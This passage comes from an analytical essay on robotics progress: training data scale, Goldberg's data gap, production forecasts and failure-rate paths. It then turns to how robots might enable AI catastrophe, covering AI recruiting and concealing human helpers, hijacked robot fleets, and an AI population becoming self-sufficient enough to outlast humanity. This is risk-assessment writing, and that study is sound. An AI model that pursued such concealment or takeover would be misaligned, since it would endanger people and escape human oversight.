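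Variety in training data seems to help more reliably than volume. Yuan and colleagues trained models on human video from a single source and on a similar amount from several sources, and the single-source models made wrist errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large. Generalist concluded from its own experiments that quality and diversity matter more than volume. A company could therefore double its hours of towel-folding data and learn very little about how its robot will handle a dishwasher.

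### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that even the largest of these collections are tiny. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) starts from an estimate that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot recordings reported at the time contained about one year of data. At that rate of collection, he wrote, a robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

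He doesn't mean this as a forecast. He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and asks how long the public and investors will wait. He made the same case again in January 2026, in an interview titled *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*. Collections have grown a good deal since his first article, as this conversion of the published figures into years of continuous recording shows:

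| Collection | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation used for GR00T 2 | 23,500 | 2.7 |
| Packages sorted by Ambi Robotics' machines | About 193,000 | 22 |
| Human video used for GR00T 2 | 402,730 | 46 |
| Wearable-device recordings used for GEN-1 | Over 500,000 | 57 |
| All of YouTube, by Goldberg's estimate | About 307 million | 35,000 |
| Text and images behind a large vision-language model | About 876 million | 100,000 |

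The gap has shrunk from a factor of 100,000 to about 1,750 if GEN-1's recordings count as robot data, but it is still about 37,000 if only teleoperation counts. How soon it could close depends on whether collection keeps accelerating. Generalist went from 270,000 hours to 500,000 in five months. If its total doubled every five months, it would reach 100,000 years of data in the early 2030s. But the same increase also fits a steady 10,000 hours a week, and at that rate it would take well over 1,600 years. Figure's Index collection would take 48 years to get there at its present pace.

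Hours are a poor measure of the shortage, though. Ambi Robotics, a company that Goldberg co-founded, had collected 22 times as much data as the largest research set he mentions. But all of it comes from machines that sort packages, and no amount of it would teach a robot to make a bed. Robots also don't have to learn everything from robot data, because most policies start from a model that has already learned things like what a cup is from the web. Nobody knows whether a robot needs 100 or 100,000 years of experience on top of that.

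Goldberg expected little from video because software can't recover precise finger movements from ordinary two-dimensional footage. LiberAI's result supports him on web video. But for the human recordings behind GEN-1 and GR00T 2, companies paid people to wear cameras or other devices. This gets around part of his objection, though the companies have to collect all the data from scratch. Force is mostly unrecorded, so Brooks's argument about touch still applies.

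He objects to simulation because tiny errors matter when objects touch. Friction and the slight bending of surfaces are hard to measure, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Simulation can, however, supply large amounts of data. NVIDIA generated the equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations in 11 hours for its earlier GR00T N1, and reported that combining them with real data improved performance by 40% over real data alone. In November 2026 Docca wrote that researchers were moving on from simulated walking to aligning gears, connecting cables and assembling small parts. GR00T 2's improvement on insertion tasks suggests that simulated practice can now help with contact, at least for rigid parts of known shape. Wet cloth and a half-full rubbish bag are much harder to simulate.

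Goldberg favours learning from robots at work. Ambi's machines and Waymo's driverless taxis combine learned models with conventional engineering, such as motion planning based on geometry, which makes them reliable enough for commercial use. People help remotely when a machine gets stuck, and recordings from paid work help improve the next version. Ambi used its experience of sorting packages to move on to stacking them. About 150,000 robots working 16 hours a day would record 100,000 years of experience in a year. But nobody will buy 150,000 general-purpose robots until they are useful, and robots that all do the same job would repeat Ambi's problem on a larger scale.

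After Goldberg's article appeared, general-purpose language models began to direct robots well, which may turn out to be the strongest reply to it. These models have learned very little from robots, yet Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120, and Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo's two-armed tasks. Much of the knowledge needed for housework evidently doesn't have to come from robot data. The scores are weaker evidence about precise movement, and Astra took 18.56 seconds to make each decision.

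### Forecasts by outsiders

According to The Robot Report, optimists such as Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, then the heads of Tesla and NVIDIA, believed that humanoids would perform surgery, replace factory workers and serve in homes "within a few short years". Forecasts like this don't distinguish between three dates that could be many years apart: when a robot first succeeds at the work, when it can do the work dependably in varied places, and when factories make such robots in large numbers.

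In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the announcement of the "first general AI system" was October 2032. One of the four conditions is that the system can assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions. The others are a long adversarial Turing test and high scores on tests of knowledge and programming. Language models already do very well on the last two, so the assembly condition may be one of the main reasons the date isn't earlier, but the median alone can't confirm that. One successful demonstration is enough, so a robot that needed 30 attempts to build the car would meet the condition despite being too unreliable for commercial work.

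In the largest survey of AI researchers, the forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers on when unaided machines would be able to do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The survey was conducted in 2023, before almost all the robots described here existed, and included no question specifically about general-purpose robots.

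In January 2018 Brooks published a list of predictions, most of them giving the earliest year he thought something could happen. For a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, his earliest dates were 2026 for a laboratory demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one. He expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030, and hoped for 2040 at the latest. He thought a robot that helps older people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, could arrive no earlier than 2028.

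None of these forecasts has clearly failed so far. Figure's robot worked in 30 unfamiliar homes in 2026, but its three chores didn't require it to climb stairs. The dates for hands are more likely to prove wrong. If GEN-1's or GR00T 2's results hold up outside their developers' laboratories, hands good enough for many factory jobs could be on sale close to Brooks's earliest date. Brooks also predicted in his 2025 essay on dexterity that within about 15 years most machines sold as humanoids would have wheels and a varying number of arms, and that investors would have lost a lot of money on today's designs.

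### Production targets and Tesla's Optimus

Companies' own forecasts are mostly about production. Tesla's plans for its humanoid, Optimus, are the best known. Musk met his first target when he promised a prototype for 2022 and showed one that September. Since then the record has been poor:

| Date | What Musk told investors | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Tesla might sell Optimus to outside buyers by the end of 2025 | Tesla had not begun selling it by then |
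| January 2025 | The plan was to build about 10,000 in 2025, and several thousand would be doing useful work by the end of the year | A year later, he said that Optimus was still in research and development and did no material work in Tesla's factories |
| January 2026 | Production would start by the end of 2026, on a line meant to make up to a million robots a year in time | The deadline had not yet passed in November 2026 |

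Tesla already builds complicated machines in large numbers, so a lack of factories is unlikely to have been the main obstacle. By Musk's own account, the robots weren't yet useful even at Tesla, which had plenty of simple jobs for them and didn't need to persuade a customer.

Agility is a second case. In 2023 it announced a factory that could make more than 10,000 Digit robots a year. Three years later, Digits had worked a total of 65,000 hours for customers, which 10,000 robots would complete in six and a half hours. Capacity isn't a promise to build, and Agility expected to start with hundreds, but both cases are good reasons to discount a production target unless customers have already used the robot and ordered more.

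Production is growing fast. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, most of them Chinese, and forecast 2.6 million in 2035, which would require growth of about 70% a year. Many of the robots shipped so far went to laboratories, schools and shows, which don't need them to do a day's work.

### Fast and slow paths

A demanding standard for a first success is that a robot completes most jobs on a long list at least once, in a place it hasn't seen, with outsiders choosing the jobs. GR00T 2's performance gives an idea of how much easier this is than dependable work. Without any demonstrations, it completed 40 of 50 selected tasks at least once, Infobae reports, but its average success rate was 40%. NVIDIA had picked the tasks from those on which the model later succeeded more than 80% of the time, so an outsider's list would be harder.

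If language models can do the planning and policies can recombine the skills they have, a robot could pass such a test in 2027 or 2028. If robots instead succeed mainly on tasks very similar to those in their training data, jobs such as cooking an unfamiliar recipe or assembling furniture will have to wait until somebody has recorded most of the steps. In that case, the Metaculus date of 2032 would be about right, or a little early.

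Dependable work depends on how fast failures decline. Figure's Helix 2.5 failed in 44% of its trials in unfamiliar homes in September 2026. Bringing that down to 1% means halving it about five and a half times:

years needed = log₂(44 / 1) × years per halving

On the same three chores, the robot gets there in mid-2029 if failures halve every six months, in early 2032 if they halve every year, and in 2037 if they halve every two years.

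The fast rate has some support. GEN-1 cut failures from 36% to 1% in five months, or five halvings, and GR00T 2 can adapt to a selected task with under three minutes of demonstrations and half an hour of training on a single gaming graphics card. But GEN-1 had trained on each of its tasks, and its developer chose which results to show. The slow rate is based on the assumption that the remaining failures are rarer and more varied, so each takes longer to find and fixing one does little to prevent the others. The usual precedent is Waymo, which began testing cars on public roads in 2009 as a Google project but first charged passengers in 2018 and opened driverless rides to the public only in 2020. Driving is harder in one respect, because its mistakes are harder to undo than, for example, dropping a towel.

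A reasonable threshold for production is a million general-purpose robots a year, since factories now install over 600,000 industrial robots of all kinds each year. Manufacturers made 13,000 general-purpose robots in 2025. They would pass a million a year in 2032 if output doubled every year, and in about 2042 if it grew by 30% a year. The fast path assumes that buyers find the robots worth having well before they reach 99%, perhaps with remote help, and that motors and hands get cheaper as volumes rise. On the slow path, early buyers don't order again, and cheaper machines with wheels and grippers, built for one kind of job, take most of the market.

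By the end of 2028, these results would favour one path over the other:

| | Favours the fast path | Favours the slow path |
|---|---|---|
| More data | Success on unfamiliar tasks keeps rising with data after developers remove near matches from training | Only prediction error keeps falling, or gains appear only on tasks in the data |
| First success | A robot completes most of a list of 100 jobs that outsiders chose | Robots still can't find and take out an object in a closed drawer without training on it |
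| Dependable work | Over 95% of whole jobs in hundreds of unfamiliar homes, with every intervention counted | Good results only after staff collect data on site, and no fall in the hours of remote help |
| Large numbers | Companies that used robots for a year order thousands more | Most sales still go to laboratories and exhibitions, and manufacturers postpone their targets again |

These paths can also mix. The results so far suggest an early first success followed by a long wait for dependable work, because language models have improved robots' planning much faster than robot hands have improved. Robots might sell in large numbers before they are dependable, if enough people buy a $20,000 robot that fails at some of its chores and a remote worker finishes them. Those sales would then fund the collection of the varied data that Goldberg says is missing.

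## What robots would add to an AI-enabled catastrophe

The pace of progress in robotics also matters for judging how an AI system could cause a catastrophe, because many scenarios require physical work at some stage, such as handling laboratory samples or repairing a power line. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three outcomes. Extinction means that every human has died. Irreversible collapse means that civilization has permanently lost the capacity to recover, although some people may survive. Permanent disempowerment means that people have lost meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way of regaining it, although they may live in comfort.

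Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step towards one of these outcomes needs its own evidence. An AI system that can break into a power company's computers, for example, may have no means of replacing a transformer afterwards. It therefore helps to sort scenarios by the physical work they need:

- Harm through computers, or through people whom an AI system pays, deceives or persuades. The people and the existing equipment do any physical work.
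- Harm that depends on skilled laboratory work.
- Harm by armed machines, or by ordinary robots that an attacker has taken over.
- Scenarios in which people are dead or no longer cooperate, and an AI system has to keep power stations, chip factories and data centres running without them.

One scenario can combine several of these. For instance, an attack might begin with hired helpers and a laboratory and leave the AI system with a failing power grid.

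### Recruiting people instead of robots

An AI system does not need a robot body to attack a computer network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. A cyberattack on a hospital or a water company can do physical damage, but it does so through equipment already there.

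If a plan required physical work, an AI system could recruit people, who are more dexterous than any robot and already live almost everywhere. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report by the American research organisation RAND, includes this possibility. In the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the report's lead author, Michael Vermeer, writes that an AI system would have to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and carry on without people to support it. Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing.

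Persuasion could also be enough for some kinds of takeover. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, writes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could plausibly control the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist who is generally sceptical of fast progress in robotics, discuss workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI system tells them. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but he doubts that people would put up with it.

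This doubt points to the main weakness of relying on people, which is that they can refuse, make mistakes or call the police. Suppose each of n helpers has an independent chance q of reporting the plan. Then

chance that nobody reports it = (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1%, a plan with 20 helpers stays secret about 82% of the time and a plan with 100 helpers about 37% of the time. With 1,000 helpers, the chance is about one in 23,000. The formula is crude because people influence one another, and those who don't know what their work is for have less to report. Still, it shows that recruitment works much better for small jobs than for large ones.

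A robot has no conscience and can't be tempted by a reward for informing, so robots could in principle replace human helpers in a plan that would otherwise involve too many people to keep secret. Today's robots would be a poor choice because they need deliveries, spare parts and visits from technicians, and the company that hosts their control model may keep a record of what they do. If a hundred robots needed ten technicians, those ten people might still talk, as might the people who sold and delivered the machines.

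It is also unclear whether a current AI system could organise such a plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that current systems lack the capabilities for a loss of control, which it defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. This judgement is based on abilities such as working autonomously and recognising when someone is testing the model, not on access to robots. The report uses evidence published before December 2025, so its judgement doesn't cover models released in 2026.

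### Laboratory work by people and by robots

Recruiting people is less useful when the job takes skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far advice from a language model can make up for a lack of laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

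The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks ranged from basic pipetting to growing cells and producing a modified virus, and together served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and in using language models. They had to find out what each task involved and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, but they could try each task as often as they liked.

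Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% interval for the models' effect runs from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

There were signs that language models helped modestly with the steps toward a finished result. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, although chance could explain the gap. The group with language models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that language models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6,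 so they may have had no effect or slightly reduced success.

Bad advice was an obstacle as well as manual skill. In the genetic-engineering task, the language models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, though newer models may do better. But people in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that language models helped novices substantially with work on a computer. Gains on computer tasks evidently don't lead to equal gains in laboratory work.

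The best recent evidence on robots is Huxiu's report that GR00T 2 succeeded 65% of the time at lining a funnel with filter paper. NVIDIA tested four laboratory procedures on Dexter, but *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* does not give individual success rates for them.

Neither the filter-paper test nor the novice trial measured an autonomous robot carrying out a whole protocol. In the novice trial, Hong and colleagues studied people working through a long protocol, while NVIDIA's filter-paper test gave a robot a short job with an easily visible result. Combining the two success rates would be meaningless because both the job and who did it differed. A robot that had to complete ten steps in a row, and managed each one 65% of the time without retries, would finish about 1% of its attempts, but nobody knows whether other laboratory steps are as hard as folding filter paper.

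Robots usually recover from mistakes by noticing a failure and trying again. This also works less well in a laboratory, where some failures are harder to see than a torn filter. A contaminated culture, for example, can look normal until the next day. A robot that judges success from camera images would keep using the spoiled material and might not detect the mistake until several steps later. The novices had the same problem, but they had weeks to work out what had gone wrong and start again.

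A better test would give a robot a harmless protocol lasting several days, in a laboratory where it had not trained. The testers would count how often a person reset the bench, fetched something or threw away a failed sample. They would also need to compare the robot with ordinary laboratory automation. Many laboratories already use machines built for one operation, such as moving liquid between standard plates, and these could take over much routine work without any progress in humanoids.

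The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is still difficult to assess how much material barriers constrain people who seek biological or chemical weapons. The novice trial suggests that lack of practical skill was still a considerable barrier in mid-2025, at least for people working alone. It provides little evidence about experienced scientists, who don't need a robot to do the manual work or instructions written for beginners.

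### Armed and hijacked machines

A machine can do serious harm without being able to handle objects well. Armed drones, for example, mainly have to travel and recognise things. Rivière and Denain found that robots reached practical use in navigation well before most kinds of manipulation. General-purpose robots would therefore add little to what drones can do in flight, but they could matter more on the ground, where people still build, charge and repair the drones.

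*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) considers what would happen if machines took over that work. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that military power rests on industrial capacity, so a small state with automated factories could field far more firepower than a populous state without them. The small state would need no defence workers to build the weapons and ever fewer soldiers to use them. If production doubled every year, a state that started two years early would have four times its rival's output.

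Binder's larger worry is political. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and he argues that this need has helped keep rulers accountable. He compares a fully automated country to a state that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its people. Citizens could permanently lose their power without a war, and a human ruler could cause this as easily as an AI system could. Binder says that none of this is inevitable.

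An attacker who hijacked the robots already in use would gain much less. Few humanoids are in use, and most run for only an hour or two before they need charging. A hijacked humanoid, especially one as heavy as Digit 5, could badly injure someone, but only someone nearby. The millions of robot arms in factories are stronger, but most are bolted to the floor behind a fence.

A different risk arises when one model in a data centre controls many robots, because an attacker who gained control of that model could misuse all of them at once. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests would not stop an attacker who replaced it. But the operator could stop the whole fleet by cutting its connection, provided each robot can halt safely. This safeguard weakens as developers put capable models on the robots themselves, as NVIDIA has done with GR00T 2 Turbo.

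### Dependence on human labour

If AI systems wiped out humanity while they still depended on people to keep them running, they would also destroy themselves. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines a milestone at which they would no longer have this dependence, which she calls a self-sufficient AI population. This is a population of AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power supply and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

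RAND's fourth requirement is much the same, and it is based on how hard people are to eliminate. Vermeer's team started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They judged that even a war using all the world's nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

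The RAND team thought that engineered pandemics and extremely potent greenhouse gases could threaten extinction, though both would be immensely difficult to produce and neither could happen by accident. To cause extinction, an AI system would also have to take further action after society began to collapse, while keeping its own power and communications running through the disaster. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that RAND found AI unlikely at present to wipe out humanity on its own, but capable of considerable devastation if it had the instructions, the access and the authority to make decisions.

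Much of the work that keeps AI running is maintenance. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), data centres, power grids and water systems depend on constant work by electricians, utility crews and repair technicians, and more than 45% of American infrastructure is rated poor or mediocre. Replacing AI chips takes much more work than maintenance, including, according to Cotra, mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers with lithography machines, and constructing buildings and power sources for the finished chips.

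Lee thinks the small remaining jobs will be especially hard to automate. Someone has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, or crawl under a floor to connect one. Even if a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, a person still has to be there for the other 1%. Such jobs are spread around the world, so a few thousand helpers in one place couldn't do them all.

Lack of knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI systems on that knowledge before anything goes wrong, and that more capable systems might work out the rest by reading, experimenting and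 learning from their mistakes.

The way robots learn now supports Lee's view, because they depend heavily on people to demonstrate, record or explain the work. Without people, a robot that met an unfamiliar fault could learn only from stored recordings, simulation and its own practice. Practice works best on short tasks that are safe to repeat, but a mistake on a high-voltage transformer might destroy both the transformer and the robot.

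Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. They disagree mostly about what is holding robots back. Cotra suspects the control model, which could improve quickly, while Lee emphasises hands, batteries, durability and the cost of repairs. Results with language models support Cotra on planning, but NVIDIA's and Google DeepMind's trouble with difficult hand movements suggests that planning alone won't be enough.

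### Limits of this protection

An AI system that depends on people has a reason to keep some of them alive and working. But this dependence does little to prevent disempowerment, because a system that controlled governments and companies could go on using human labour. It also doesn't protect most people from being killed, since the system would need only those whose work it couldn't replace.

The argument also assumes that the AI system needs to survive to achieve its goals. AI Impacts, a research group, points out in a post that an AI system that kills everyone before securing its whole supply chain risks its own future. A system without long-term goals might take that risk anyway, although it would also have less reason to seize resources. The post cites murder-suicide as evidence that intelligent beings sometimes destroy both others and themselves. A system could also overestimate how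 well it would manage without people.

An AI might not have to rebuild the whole economy at once. If people vanished suddenly, they would leave behind solar panels, computer chips, vehicles and warehouses full of spare parts. A few AI systems on solar power could keep running for years on these supplies with a small number of robots, provided that the robots could find the parts, fit them and repair one another. Fewer robots would be needed at the start, but they would need nearly the same skills. In tests, today's robots have trouble taking an object out of a drawer when they haven't been trained on that task, and dismantling an unfamiliar machine is much harder.

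### What 100,000 robots could do

A simple estimate shows how much labour a large fleet would supply. Suppose that 100,000 robots each work 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed, which is about how fast people worked in PhAIL's first trials when they teleoperated a robot arm instead of using their own hands. Then

shifts per day = robots × hours per day × relative speed / 8

which gives 100,000 × 20 × 0.25 / 8, or 62,500 eight-hour shifts a day, before failures and repairs. Each robot supplies 0.625 shifts a day. A full-time employee who works 230 days a year averages 0.63 shifts a day over the whole year, so in this estimate one robot does almost exactly as much as one employee.

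An electricity industry with 400,000 employees, roughly the size of the one in the United States, would supply about 252,000 shifts a day, four times as many as the robots. Some of those employees work in offices, and software might do their jobs. If half of the jobs were manual, the fleet could cover about half of the manual work, but only if the robots could do every task involved, including climbing poles in a storm and travelling between sites. One country's power supply is also only a small part of what chip production needs.

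Repairs could take up much of the fleet's time. Let r be the hours of repair, at human speed, that a robot needs for every hour it works, and s its speed relative to a person. If robots do all the repairs themselves at that same speed, then

share of the fleet's time left for other work = 1 − r / s

With s at 0.25, three minutes of repair per working hour (r = 0.05) would use a fifth of the fleet's time and leave 50,000 shifts a day. At 15 minutes per hour, the robots would spend all their time repairing one another. People work four times as fast and could easily keep such robots running, so a machine that is economical in a staffed factory might be useless without people. The formula also leaves out the work of making spare parts.

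Neither Figure's record at BMW nor Agility's record with Digit includes the repair hours needed to calculate r. The value of r would be one of the most informative numbers a manufacturer could publish for customers and for anyone studying this kind of scenario.

The total amount of labour that AI systems need is even less certain. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees, but nobody has mapped the whole supply chain to check. If the number were 20 million and each robot replaced one person, 100,000 robots would do 0.5% of the work. Twenty million is about 1,500 times the number of humanoids that manufacturers shipped in 2025. If shipments doubled every year after that, the total shipped, including robots that had since worn out, would pass 20 million in 2035. Manufacturers could therefore make enough robots for Cotra's ten-year forecast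 if production grew rapidly, but the robots would also have to be able to do the jobs.

### Fast growth in robot production

Binder thinks the number of robots could grow quickly once AI can do all the cognitive work that people do, which he calls AGI. At present, a new factory is of little use without people to staff it. If factories could make robots to do that work, an economy could put most of its output into building more factories and robots.

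To estimate how fast this could go, Binder uses input-output tables, in which the American government records what each of 402 industries buys from every other. The method finds the fastest rate at which all of the industries could grow together while supplying one another. Reduced to a single industry, the calculation is

growth rate = share reinvested × output left after costs / equipment needed

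Suppose, using invented numbers, that a factory uses $60 of equipment to produce $100 of output a year, and that materials and wear use up $50 of that output. If the owners reinvest the remaining $50, the growth rate is 50/60, or 0.83 a year, and with continuous compounding output doubles in about ten months. If they reinvest half of it, doubling takes about 20 months.

Using the real tables, Binder finds that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. He assumes no new technology. He says even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the result, because they make up such a small part of output. He also argues that running out of minerals wouldn't stop growth, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output. Replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling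 time to nearly two years.

The start would be slower, since robots and the machines that make them are scarce. In Binder's simulation, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Demand for human workers might even rise for a while, because people would have to build the first automated factories.

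The weakness of current robots is only a partial objection to this argument. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a person paid $30 an hour, but he assumes it works around the clock at full human speed. At a quarter of that speed for 20 hours a day, it would pay for itself in 200 days, which is still a good return if repairs are cheap. Binder's growth model still holds if slow robots raise the cost of each job, but not if robots can't do the job at all.

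Binder expects AGI to solve that problem. He writes that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for decades, and that people have long used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with simple hooks that have no sense of touch. These examples show that limited hardware can do skilled work under good control, but people usually arranged the work around the equipment, and a surgeon using a manipulator has staff in the room.

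In an Anthropic experiment on robot control, language models supervised a VLA that moved a robot arm. The combined system did worse than the VLA alone, although the best models closed most of the gap. The strongest models did improve results on tasks the VLA couldn't do alone. Language models are therefore becoming useful supervisors, but a model that is very good at remote office work isn't automatically good at controlling a robot. Binder might answer that such a model isn't yet AGI, and he agrees that current systems aren't close to AGI. His forecast of what would follow AGI can't be tested until somebody builds it.

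Others expect an even faster change. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, describes superintelligent systems that create a robot economy within months. Car factories would switch to making robots, which share many components with cars, as factories switched to making weapons in wartime. At an intermediate stage, AI systems might coach unskilled people through the work. Tesla's trouble making Optimus useful suggests that car factories aren't enough. Kokotajlo's timing depends on superintelligence removing that obstacle, and it is also far shorter than the time it takes to double the electricity supply in Binder's model.

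*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought, describes three phases, in which AI systems direct first human workers, then machines that can build more of themselves, and finally factories that assemble products atom by atom. During the first phase, an AI-run economy could grow quickly while depending on people as much as ever. The final phase might need no humanoids, so trials of today's robots are little help in judging whether it is possible.

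Even if Binder is right about growth, the economy may still depend on people when output takes off. He argues that a few tasks only people can do wouldn't hold growth back much. If people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. But this assumes the people are still there. If they vanished, having no one to do that one task could completely stop a power station or a chip factory, however many robots did the other 19.

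A takeover could become much easier well before robots can do every job, because partial automation would reduce the number of people needed to keep the machines running. If AI systems now depend on 20 million people, robots that did 95% of the work would reduce that to one million, and robots that did 99.9% would reduce it to 20,000. Cotra considers the number of people needed critical, because an AI system that needed only thousands or hundreds might find enough of them by coercion or among willing collaborators.

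### What would change the answer

Robots of late 2026 make local harm by hijacked machines somewhat more feasible, and the other scenarios hardly at all. The changes that would alter this are different in each case:

| Scenario | What robots add in late 2026 | What would make them matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Harm through computers or recruited people | Almost nothing, since people and existing equipment do the work | Robots that work for months without technicians, in plans too large to keep secret among people |
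| Skilled laboratory work | Single steps, with no public test of a whole protocol | Reliable completion of long protocols in unfamiliar laboratories, including finding and correcting hidden mistakes |
| Armed or hijacked machines | A local danger from a small number of robots | Hundreds of thousands of robots that run without a network connection, or robots that build and service weapons without people |
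| Running power, chips and factories without people | No realistic substitute for human labour | Tens of millions of robots, or far fewer living off existing supplies, that can repair one another and do every essential job |

The last of these would take more than a large rise in robot numbers. A million robots that fold laundry and move totes would add a lot of labour to the economy, but they couldn't replace the electricians who keep an AI system's power on. A smaller fleet that could maintain a power station for a year, make its own spare parts and deal with faults nobody had shown it would be a much more serious sign. Developers could test parts of this safely by having robots service other robots in a closed workshop, and could publish how many hours of human help the robots needed.
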